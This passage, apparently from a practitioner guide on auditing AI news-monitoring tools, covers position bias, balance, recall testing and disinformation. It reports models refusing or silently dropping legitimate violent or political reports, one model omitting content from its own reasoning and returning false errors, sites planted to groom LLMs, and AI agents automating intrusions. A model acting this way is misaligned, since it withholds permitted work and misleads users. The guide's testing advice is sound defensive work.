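When a model summarises several articles, the one it reads first may carry more weight. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The model summarised each set in all six possible orders, under instructions to represent all sides fairly. The summaries scored as closer in meaning to whichever article came first, with no difference between the second and third. The effect was modest, with position accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for the opposed ones. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect.

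*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), however, found no significant difference in quality or balance when 13 open-weight models summarised sets of political news articles in four different orders. It used different models and measures from Ma's study, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a team shouldn't rely heavily on Ma's alone.

A third study, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the size of position bias depends on the model. It gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. Accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by an average of 8 points for the smallest model and about 2 for GPT-5.2. The gaps were somewhat wider in Spanish and Arabic than in English. Models that reason at length before answering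 showed almost no position bias, though they cost more to run. Finding one answer is easier than weighing twenty reports against each other, so the same may not be fully true when these models write summaries.

The order of the articles is probably a minor worry in a tool that writes its summaries with a strong reasoning model. It deserves more attention if the vendor uses a small, fast model, as a vendor that summarises thousands of stories a day has good reason to do. The ranking step usually puts the highest-scoring article first, so if the ranking favours a famous outlet, a summary that leans towards the first article would favour that outlet a second time.

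The effect of article order on a summary is the easiest distortion to test. A tester has the tool summarise the same ten articles about one event five times, each time in a different order. Because models seldom write the same paragraph twice, it helps to run one order several times as well. If the main point changes between orders but not between repeated runs of the same order, the tool has the problem.

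### Whose view survives the summary

Suppose the miners' union says the march will continue until the company signs an agreement, and the company says the mine is operating normally. A two-line summary can include both claims, include only one, or blend them into something neither side said.

Huang and colleagues studied this kind of loss in summaries of American political news. Each set of articles contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of one event. They scored the summaries on five measures, including how evenly each summary represented the three leanings, how many of the people, places and organisations in the articles it mentioned, and whether it kept the articles' tone towards them. The models consistently gave centrist coverage too little room and partisan coverage too much. Medium-sized models generally did better than the largest in the same family, so paying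 for a bigger model may not produce fairer summaries. Software made most of these judgements by classifying sentences, and it makes mistakes. The models tested were also open-weight and came from families that are no longer the newest.

The left-right divide in Washington is a poor match for the positions of a union, a mining company and a ministry in Lima, but the results of trying to fix the imbalance with prompts probably carry over. The researchers tried four prompts that asked for fair treatment, and some improved the balance in some models. But in all three model families, summaries written under these prompts mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. None of the prompts improved tone much. A risk team might accept a slightly lopsided summary more readily than one that omits the name of a second mine, so it should check for missing names whenever someone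 adds "be balanced" to a prompt.

A narrower instruction may work better. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how Wikipedia's different language editions tell the same history. In one experiment, the researchers took conflicting claims about the Night Attack at Târgoviște, a fifteenth-century battle, from the Romanian and Turkish articles and asked a model for a neutral summary. With an ordinary prompt, the model tried to settle the disagreement, often by adopting one side's version, and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. With a prompt to preserve the conflict, it attributed each disputed claim to its side and scored 1.00. The test was small and covered only one battle, so the perfect score is weak evidence. Still, the instruction is easy to try, and readers can check whether the summary attributes each disputed claim to its side.

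A summary that reads too smoothly may be hiding a dispute. If the underlying articles disagree about how many people marched or who started the violence, and the summary gives one version without attribution, it favors one side. To check for this, a team can take a few disputed events each month, list who said what in the articles, and see which speakers the summary left out. If the same kind of speaker is usually missing, such as the union, the summaries are biased against it.

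### Violent and politically sensitive reports

Risk intelligence is full of reports of killings, riots and accusations against governments, the kind of material that models and content filters handle least predictably. A tool can mislabel such a report, refuse to process it, or leave out the sensitive part.

Labels matter because later steps filter and rank by them. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) is closer to real risk work than any of the studies above. It tested how well models sorted 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The answers were compared with those of ACLED, a project whose staff code such events by hand. Four small general-purpose models matched ACLED's labels for 62% to 79% of events. One, Gemma, labelled 18% of battles as violence against civilians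 but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. Two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on ACLED's African data matched its labels for 94% to 97% of events.

The specially trained models were highly accurate but still biased. In Nigeria they were 36.5% more likely to treat violence as legitimate combat when state forces carried it out than when armed groups did so in similar circumstances. A company that relied on those labels could underestimate the danger to its staff from soldiers and police. In Cameroon, adding a phrase that cast one side as illegitimate changed the general-purpose models' labels in up to two-thirds of cases. Nearly every model labelled protests correctly, so the Juliaca march would probably have been at risk of mislabelling only once the shooting started.

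These general-purpose models are tiny by current standards, and the strongest models would surely do better. But a vendor has a good reason to use a cheap model for labelling, because the tool labels everything it collects. A team can test the labels by taking a few dozen reports of clashes, changing only "police" to "unidentified armed group", and checking whether the category or severity changes.

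Refusals can remove a report altogether. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 men who had survived shootings. They found that guardrails meant to block harmful output led to substantial "narrative erasure", in which parts of the men's stories disappeared, even though nobody was asking for help to hurt anyone. The study shows that guardrails can interfere with legitimate work, though a commercial tool may well lose less, because larger models are usually better at telling a description of violence from a request for it.

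Political refusals depend more on who made the model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested otherwise identical requests about activities in China, in other countries and in fictional places. Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when the activity was in China. The potential for collective action was the strongest trigger, ahead of criticism of the government, and the models refused even some requests about peaceful pro-government gatherings. A strike at a supplier's factory in Guangdong is collective action, so a company that buys components there should know whether any part of its tool uses a Chinese model.

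The developer's country doesn't fully predict how a model will handle political claims. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models comply with requests to produce such claims, ten of 19 models treated claims critical of China much as they treated other political topics. Some of the blocking came from the model supplier's filter rather than the model. Running the model on one's own hardware, as Solopova and colleagues did when commercial filters blocked their war reports, would solve only part of the problem, because *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found the same gap between China and elsewhere in models that anyone can download.

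Most of these tests asked a model to write something or to answer a question. A model summarising an existing report may refuse less often, but it may also drop the difficult part without refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek blocked only 12 of them outright (about 2%), but in many of the others its answer left out sensitive content that had appeared in its written reasoning, or recast that content in terms closer to the government's. Counting only refusals would miss these cases.

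Even refusals can be hard to count. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia and recorded when they refused. DeepSeek often returned an invalid-request error even though the request was valid. In a vendor's log, that looks like a technical fault, and an engineer would probably set the software to skip the item. Refusals in the study also changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so an upgrade can alter which reports disappear.

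A higher error rate for some subjects than for others suggests that the tool is failing on reports because of their content. If 1% of trade reports fail to process but 6% of reports on massacres do, the network is unlikely to be the cause. Summaries can also omit material without leaving an error in the log. To catch these omissions, a team can keep a fixed set of about thirty difficult reports, including some on protests in countries whose companies supplied the model, and run them again after each change of model. Someone then has to check the summaries against the originals.

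### What the tool learns about its reader

Vendors promise leaders a brief that fits their priorities. Such a brief has to leave some news out, and a director loses nothing by not seeing news about countries where the company has no business. When the narrowing follows a written requirement, it appears in the register and somebody has approved it. Narrowing is harder to govern when an assistant infers the reader's priorities from past conversations.

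*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how a memory system, which extracts facts about the user and supplies them to the model later, affects the variety of a model's answers. It used 1,000 test cases built from real conversations with chatbots. Each case has a long history in which the user reveals a preference, followed by an open question on a related topic but in a different situation. Six models answered each question ten times, and the researchers grouped answers that would give the user much the same thing. All ten answers fell into one group in about 6% of cases without memory and about 34% with it. A broader measure of variety fell by about a third with memory.

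Memory systems reduced the variety of the model's answers by about a fifth to nearly a half, depending on the system. Giving the model the whole conversation history left variety about the same on average. The narrowing seems to come from how memory systems reduce a person to a few stored preferences and bring them up whenever they look relevant. Simple steps that users could take themselves didn't restore the lost variety.

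The test used the kind of questions people ask a general assistant and compared repeated answers to one question. A daily brief is a single selection from the news, and nobody seems to have measured how memory affects one, but the same mechanism could easily apply. A chief executive who has asked about US tariffs all spring may ask in June what to worry about in Latin America. The assistant, having stored "interested in tariffs" in its memory, could answer with Mexican export duties and leave out Peru. The executive would find this relevant and well informed, and might ask a follow-up question about tariffs, which would also go into the memory.

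Tariffs may be the right answer, so a team can't judge from one reply. The team can ask the tool the same question several times from the executive's account and several times from a new account with the same written requirements but no history, then compare the lists. For a daily brief, it can have the tool produce a second version from the account with no history once a week. If a serious event appears only in that version, an analyst should send it to the executive, then check what the tool has stored about the executive and delete anything nobody would have approved as a requirement.

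## Measuring what the tool leaves out

A team may know that its filter is biased against Spanish reports or little-known outlets and still not know how many relevant reports the filter discards. To estimate that number, someone has to read some of the discarded reports. Lawyers have done this for years, and the same arithmetic works for news.

### The elusion test

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests, and a large company may have millions to search. Software scores the documents, and people read only the ones that score well. To check what this misses, lawyers run an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample from the unread documents and count the relevant ones.

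In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a case published by FindLaw, one company sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had excluded and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the full excluded set would contain about 490 relevant documents, though the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 1,800.

The test uses three measures, which Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define formally. For a news tool, precision is the share of the shown items that were relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant items that the tool showed. The elusion rate is the share of the discard pile that was in fact relevant. Two formulas connect them:

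missed items (M) = elusion rate × size of the discard pile

recall = relevant items shown ÷ (relevant items shown + M)

Suppose the copper buyer's tool collects 10,000 items a day and shows 200, of which 120 are relevant, so its precision is 60%. An analyst reads a random 1,000 of the 9,800 discarded items and finds four relevant ones, so the elusion rate is 0.4%. The number of relevant items missed, M, is then 0.004 × 9,800, or about 39 a day, and recall is 120 ÷ 159, or about 75%.

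This tool misses a quarter of the relevant items, even though its elusion rate is only 0.4%. The rate is low mainly because relevant items are rare. A vendor that quotes only an elusion rate therefore gives the customer very little information.

### How much four items can prove

A different sample of 1,000 items from the same pile might easily contain two relevant ones, or seven. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For four finds in 1,000, the interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.11% to 1.02%. The tool could therefore be missing from 11 to 100 relevant items a day, which puts recall between about 92% and 55%. A buyer might be happy with 92%, but at 55% the tool misses nearly half the relevant reports.

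Even if a sample of 1,000 rejected items contained nothing relevant, the tool could still be missing 36 relevant items a day, with recall of 77%. Some lawyers nevertheless treat zero finds as the pass mark. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes such a test, in which the reviewer sets the highest acceptable elusion rate beforehand.

Dimm calculates in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* that a review with recall of 94% or less will usually fail a zero-find test designed to rule out recall below 70%. If the copper buyer's tool had recall of 90%, which would be very good, a sample of 1,000 excluded items would still include at least one relevant item about three-quarters of the time.

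A team can narrow the range by pooling its daily samples into a larger one. Reading 200 discarded items each working day gives 4,000 in a month, and reading 500 a day gives 10,000. The table assumes that the team keeps finding relevant items at the same rate.

| Discarded items read | Relevant items found | Estimated missed per day | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
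| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 39 | 75% | 55% to 92% |
| 4,000 | 16 | 39 | 75% | 65% to 84% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 39 | 75% | 69% to 81% |

Reading four times as many items roughly halves the width of the interval. At half a minute per item, 10,000 items would take one person about two working weeks. Pooling also assumes that the tool stayed the same all month. If the vendor changed the model on the 12th, the result is an average of two different filters.

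Many lawyers settled on a sample of 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of that size can estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But two percent of the copper buyer's discard pile is 196 items a day, more than the number of relevant items the tool shows. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people who quote a sample size by its margin of error for falsely implying that the sample will measure recall just as precisely.

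The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), instead based the sample size on the margin of error in recall. It asked for a margin of no more than three percentage points either way and capped the sample at 2,500 discarded documents. The copper buyer would have to read more than 30,000 discarded items to reach that margin, so few news teams will measure their recall that precisely.

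### Who judges the sample

The recall estimate depends on how accurately analysts judge the items. An analyst who knows that every item came from the discard pile expects to find nothing relevant, and may dismiss a borderline item. In the example, dismissing one such item would cut the finds from four to three and raise the estimated recall from 75% to 80%.

Lawyers have a good way to measure what a document review misses, set out in a protocol from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). A company draws 500 documents that its review marked as relevant, 500 that people read and rejected, and 2,000 that software excluded before anyone read them. It mixes them and removes any sign of which group each came from. An expert then judges whether each is relevant, and the company scales up the results from each group separately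 to estimate recall.

The second group is easy to forget, and leaving it out can make recall look much higher than it is. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example with five million documents. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimated recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 37%, mostly because reviewers had read and wrongly rejected an estimated 300,000 relevant documents. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But in 2025 a federal court in New Jersey also chose the three-group method over a proposal to sample only the unread documents.

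In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP reported a similar result from a real comparison of two searches of about 45,000 documents from a public archive on opioids. One search used a language model, and the other used older software with 24 human reviewers. The older method's elusion test found no relevant documents, which put its recall at 100%. An expert also judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how either method had classified them, and that sample put the older method's recall at 64%. The elusion test could not detect relevant documents that the reviewers had read and rejected.

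The language model found 88% of the relevant documents, but only 29% of what it flagged was relevant, against 39% for the older method. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, had earlier tested the same product on 1,600 documents from another matter and measured 89% recall and 85% precision, with results that varied by document type. So a modern model can be a good filter, but a vendor can't promise the same figures for a different collection.

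A risk team should therefore also sample three groups of items: those the tool showed, those that analysts on the team or at the vendor rejected, and those the software dropped. Relevance in a lawsuit stays fairly stable, but an intelligence requirement can change in a week, so the people judging relevance need the requirement as it was worded on the day each item arrived.

Reviewers also need to work in pairs, because people disagree about relevance more than they expect. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote an earlier researcher who put the practical ceiling for a search at 65% recall and 65% precision, since people agree only to about that level. Software has since exceeded that ceiling, but people still disagree about relevance.

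Redgrave's expert later reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected but the model had flagged, this time with the model's reasoning in front of him, and changed his mind on ten. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron calculates that the expert had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron adds that no second expert checked whether he had corrected real errors or had merely been persuaded by the model's reasoning.

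Two analysts can judge each item's relevance separately, without seeing the tool's score or explanation, and a third can settle disagreements. The tool's own model can't serve as a judge. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues explain in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance judgements are independent of the process under test. For the same reason, an analyst who helped set the cut-off shouldn't judge the items it dropped.

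Each judge should also say whether the reader had already seen the event in another report. Under the *Broiler Chicken* order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but it also matters whether the missed documents are new and important or just duplicates. If three of the analyst's four finds describe a strike already on the screen, the tool has missed one event, and its recall for events is better than 75%.

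### One coup and fifty protests

If fifty protests and one coup affect the company's business in a month, a tool that shows every protest but omits the coup has 98% recall. Any director would prefer a tool that shows the coup and half the protests, even though its recall is only 51%.

Reporting recall alongside a list of every serious event the tool missed is simpler than weighting events by severity, such as by counting a coup as fifty protests. The weights would be guesses, and the tool could still get a good total after missing a coup.

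A plain random sample will rarely add to that list. If one report of a coup is among 9,800 discarded items, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including it. Stratified sampling can improve those odds by dividing the discarded items by region, language or severity and reading more from the groups where a miss would do the most harm. For the copper buyer, the same 1,000 readings might be divided as follows.

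| Part of the discard pile | Items | Read | Relevant items found | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruvian outlets | 300 | 300 | 6 | 6 |
| Violence or unrest elsewhere | 500 | 250 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 450 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 9,800 | 1,000 | 9 | 30 |

The team has to scale up each row separately. If it treated the nine finds as coming from a simple random sample, it would estimate 88 missed items instead of 30.

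The analyst has now read everything the tool discarded from Peru, so that figure is exact, apart from any mistakes in judgement. But the estimate for "everything else" is based on a single find, and the true number could be anywhere from 1 to about 110. With stratification this heavy, the buyer learns a lot about Peru but rather little about overall recall, so a team that wants both should also keep drawing a plain random sample.

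The tool's own severity label is a poor way to choose the second row, because mislabelling may be why the tool discarded a report. A list of words such as *golpe* (coup), *muertos* (dead) and *toque de queda* (curfew) is cruder, but its mistakes are different from the tool's.

### Replaying events that mattered

Sampling the discarded reports cannot reveal reports that the tool never collected. Losses at successive steps also compound. In an example from ACEDS, a keyword search finds 50% of the relevant documents and a review then finds 70% of those, for a combined recall of 35%. If the copper buyer's sources carry 80% of the relevant reports and the filter shows 75% of those, the reader sees 60% of the relevant reports.

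Seeding can test both steps. The team lists perhaps twenty past events that it would have been embarrassed to miss, including small ones that mattered only to this company, such as the Juliaca march. It first checks whether the tool collected a report of each event at the time. It then runs the collected reports through a test copy of the tool, mixed with ordinary news from the same day, and records which events the tool shows, how high they rank, and how long they take to appear. Using a test copy keeps old or invented events out of the feed that executives read.

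The result is easy to overrate. People can only recall events they eventually heard about, so the list leaves out anything that everyone missed. The model's training data may also include accounts of a famous coup, which could lead it to rate the first reports as important because of what happened later. Events from after the model's training are safer to use. For older events, the team can change the names and places, although this also changes the filter's input.

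Twenty events are also too few for a reliable percentage. If 18 reach the screen, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The two that don't are still worth investigating, because the team knows what they were and can trace the step that dropped them.

### Swaps and a second selector

Elusion tests estimate how much the tool misses. To find out why, a team can change one thing about the input and see whether the selection changes.

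The first such test swaps source labels, because models may favour an item because of its publisher. The team runs 200 items, half from famous outlets and half from local ones, through the filter four times: twice unchanged, once with the sources hidden, and once with the famous and local labels exchanged. When hiding or exchanging labels, the team does the same to the web address and any mention of the outlet in the text.

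The two unchanged runs show how much the filter varies on its own. If six decisions differ between those runs but forty differ after the labels are swapped, the labels are affecting the selection. The team should also note the direction of the changes, since forty that mostly favour whichever item has the famous label are worse than forty that cancel out.

Order can affect a filter as well as a summary if the software gives the model items in batches. For a batch of 20, the team can run the filter 20 times, moving every item along one place each time so that each appears once in every position. If the filter keeps 40% of items when they are first and 25% when they are fifteenth, it is leaving out some reports because of their position. Smaller batches may help, and scoring each item alone removes the problem but costs more.

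The team can also run a second selector, such as a keyword search or a model from another supplier, and read the items that only one of the two selected. Far more of these items will be relevant than items picked at random, so this is a much better use of the analysts' time. Comparing the two selections also gives a rough estimate of how many relevant items both missed.

Suppose the tool shows 120 relevant items, the second selector finds 100, and 80 are on both lists. The second selector found 80 of the tool's 120, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all relevant items, there are 150 in total. The two lists together contain 140 different items, so both missed about ten.

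This calculation assumes that the two selectors miss things independently, but they usually miss some of the same items. A short report in Spanish from an unknown station, for example, is hard for both. The true number of misses is then higher than ten. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate estimator of population size to document review, and the estimator performed well in simulations. A news team can use such methods to track monthly changes, but it still needs the random sample to show what all the selectors missed.

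### Omissions inside a summary

A report can pass every filter and still lose its most important detail when the tool summarizes it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five invented statements.

An omission is hard to check because the summary contains no sentence to compare with the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) starts with a fact in the source and changes it, for example from "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds". It then measures the probability a model assigns to the same summary given each version of the source. The change should lower that probability if the summary includes the fact, and make little difference if the summary leaves it out.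 The main version of the method averages the effect of up to three replacements.

The test used 80 matched pairs of summaries of meetings and similar discussions. One summary in each pair contained the chosen fact and the other didn't. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary with an omission than to one without, where guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825 across four models, against 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts. It did best on quantities and worse on the reasons for decisions.

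When the researchers gave each pair the replacements meant for a different pair, the score fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the chosen fact. A label-swap test needs a similar control, such as changing the reporter's name and checking that the selection stays the same.

But the method also responds to wording. Its score fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases. The method needs the probability of every word in a given summary, which many commercial models don't provide, and someone has to choose which facts to check.

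The second half of that last limit is less serious for a risk team, because the team's requirements already suggest which facts matter, such as which mine, which road, how many people and until when. An analyst can write five such questions for each type of event and check whether the summary answers them. A strong current model could do most of the checking. The text-comparison methods in the study scored poorly, but they relied on small, older models, so their scores are no reason to avoid using a current one.

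OmitEHR uses summaries written by doctors to learn which facts matter. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions with such summaries and trained a small model to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the system flags any that are missing.

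Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced the flags. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 real omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a method in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence. The averages for omissions confirmed by both clinicians were 2.84 and 0.68, respectively. Each check cost between 3 and 13 US cents and took under 20 seconds.

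The study found that many of the flags were right, but the number of omissions the system failed to flag is unknown because nobody read the full records.

A government office or bank could train a similar model if it had kept years of human-written briefs together with the material the analysts read. At one brief every working day, reaching 5,000 would take about twenty years, so most companies would have to use fewer examples or the five questions. A model trained on old briefs would also learn the habits of the analysts who wrote them. If those analysts never mentioned miners' marches in Juliaca, the model wouldn't flag a summary that left one out.

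### When to test and what should stop a release

A small daily sample suits most teams better than a large annual one. Reading fifty discarded items each working day takes under half an hour and adds up to 1,000 items in a month. A second judge reviews every item that looks relevant and some that don't. The team can read its most important strata every week. It should run seeded events, label swaps and order tests before any change to the model, the prompt, the cut-off or the list of sources, and after any serious miss.

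The team should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give lawyers the same advice and warn against using a fixed recall target for every case. Nobody has established a proper target for geopolitical news, and the 70% to 80% in the *Broiler Chicken* order comes from a very different setting. It seems reasonable to block a new version of a tool if it drops a seeded event that the company has classed as serious, shows clearly fewer relevant items than the current version from any region or language that matters, or fails an overall recall test that the team chose in advance.

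Dimm offers a good test for the third rule. The team reads random items from everything the tool collected, whether shown or discarded, until it has found 25 relevant ones, then counts how many of those the tool had shown. If the answer is clear, the team stops. Otherwise, it reads on to the next row.

| Relevant items found so far | Fail if the tool showed | Pass if the tool showed |
|---|---|---|
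| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

These limits are for a team that wants recall of about 75%. A tool with recall below 70% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one above 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. The copper buyer would read about 1,600 items to find the first 25 relevant ones. The test would require reading about 3,100 items on average if true recall were 90%, but about 17,000 if it were exactly 75%, so the test is short only when the tool's recall is well above or below 75%.

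When a version fails, the team needs to fix it and then test it on a fresh sample. Lewis and colleagues show that lowering the cut-off until the old sample passes overstates recall. In their simplest case, a team aims for 50% recall and has a sample of ten relevant documents. If it stops as soon as the process has found five of them, true recall averages about 45%.

If the version already in use fails, switching it off may leave readers with nothing. The team can instead go back to an earlier version or have an analyst read the reporting on the affected region, and tell readers about the gap until it is fixed.

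These measurements require access to the items the tool discarded, which the customer has to secure in the contract. For each discarded item, the team needs the original text and any translation, the source, the time it arrived, its score, the step that dropped it, and the versions of the model and prompt. The team also needs a test copy of the tool for replays and swaps. The customer should draw the random sample itself, because even a well-meaning vendor might leave out duplicates or items that failed to process.

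If the vendor refuses, the customer can still keep its own list of events reported by local managers, a second tool and the local press, and check how many the tool displayed. This gives a rough estimate of the tool's recall on those events, but it can't show which step dropped the missing ones.

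## Guarding against planted, false and recycled source material

A tool with excellent recall can still mislead its readers, because a false report can be relevant. If someone invents a story that soldiers have shot miners in Juliaca, the copper buyer's filter should score it highly. Anyone who can publish a website can feed material to a tool that reads thousands of public pages a day, and no person checks most of those pages first.

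### Fakes made for software and for people

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network started in April 2022, has grown to cover 49 countries in dozens of languages, and produces nothing original. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network is meant to influence chatbots more than human readers. This tactic is known as "LLM (large language model) grooming" (Meduza, 2025).

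NewsGuard is inferring the operators' motives, but a monitoring tool has the same problem whatever those motives are. If it ranks events by volume of coverage, 150 copies of one story can look like a major event. Planted text can reach a model through its training data or the pages a tool retrieves. A risk team has little control over how a model it rents is trained, but it can decide which pages the tool collects.

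Other fakes imitate trusted outlets. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The magazine never reported this, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video. When the testers asked Meta AI about the claim, it named *Le Point* as the source and warned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. Because models tend to favour outlets they recognise, imitating one may help a fake pass the relevance filter as well as deceive the reader.

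### How often AI assistants repeat false claims

The *Le Point* question was part of the most recent large test, which NPR and NewsGuard ran in mid-July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). Six popular chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions in English. On average, they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. Some of the other answers were muddled but partly right, so the chatbots fully repeated the falsehood less than a quarter of the time.

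The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines, which sometimes returned a first page where every relevant link repeated the false story. But the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, while Bing's mostly failed to. A dashboard summary is probably more like these summaries than like a chatbot's answer, since it condenses whatever the search returned, often with a cheap model. A vendor therefore can't assume its product does as well as the chatbots.

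Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection is reasonable for the general public, but risk teams routinely ask about newly disputed events.

NewsGuard's own regular audits show somewhat higher rates. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round used only ten claims, so a change of a few points between rounds means little. NewsGuard picks claims that are already spreading, which makes the test harder than an average day's news. It also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells ratings that AI companies could use to avoid such errors. The chatbots it tested are no longer the newest. The 2026 results suggest that popular assistants still fail on roughly a quarter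 of questions about false claims that are already spreading, with large differences between products.

The older figures need more care. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots' rate of false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, as The Decoder points out, the chatbots gained web search and went from declining 31% of the questions to declining none. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%, a real increase but much less than double. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that web access and fewer refusals also made the chatbots more useful for some questions.

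Some published failure rates include refusals to answer. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports a 40% "fail rate" for June 2025, which combines 28.5% false answers with 11.5% non-answers. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of measure and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. False answers and non-answers have different remedies in a risk tool, so a buyer should ask a vendor for separate figures.

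Other audits count citations. For its October 2025 investigation, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, including some that the European Union has banned, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. An answer can cite such an outlet without presenting its claims as fact, and an analyst who wants to know Moscow's position on peace talks has to read Russian state media. In the 2026 test, NPR found that AI answers cited state-linked sites about as often as search engines linked to them. But Claude's answers contained more of these sources when it failed to debunk a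 story than when it succeeded.

Published corrections don't always stop AI models from repeating false claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation both before and after its fact checks appeared. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR of early findings that AI tools make more errors where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If that holds for risk tools, they are most vulnerable in places with few reporters, such as Juliaca.

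### The breach of a US open-source system

An attacker can also break into the tool itself. On 24 November 2026, the news site Nextgov reported that hackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) used to analyse open-source material. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over and hadn't affected classified systems. Nextgov also linked the attack to Artex, an AI hacking tool, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report republished in The Straits Times, says the breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

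A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a defensive tool, but hackers adapted it. It uses AI agents to automate attacks, typically by trying known flaws that the target hasn't patched (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The FBI warned on 13 November that some Artex intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

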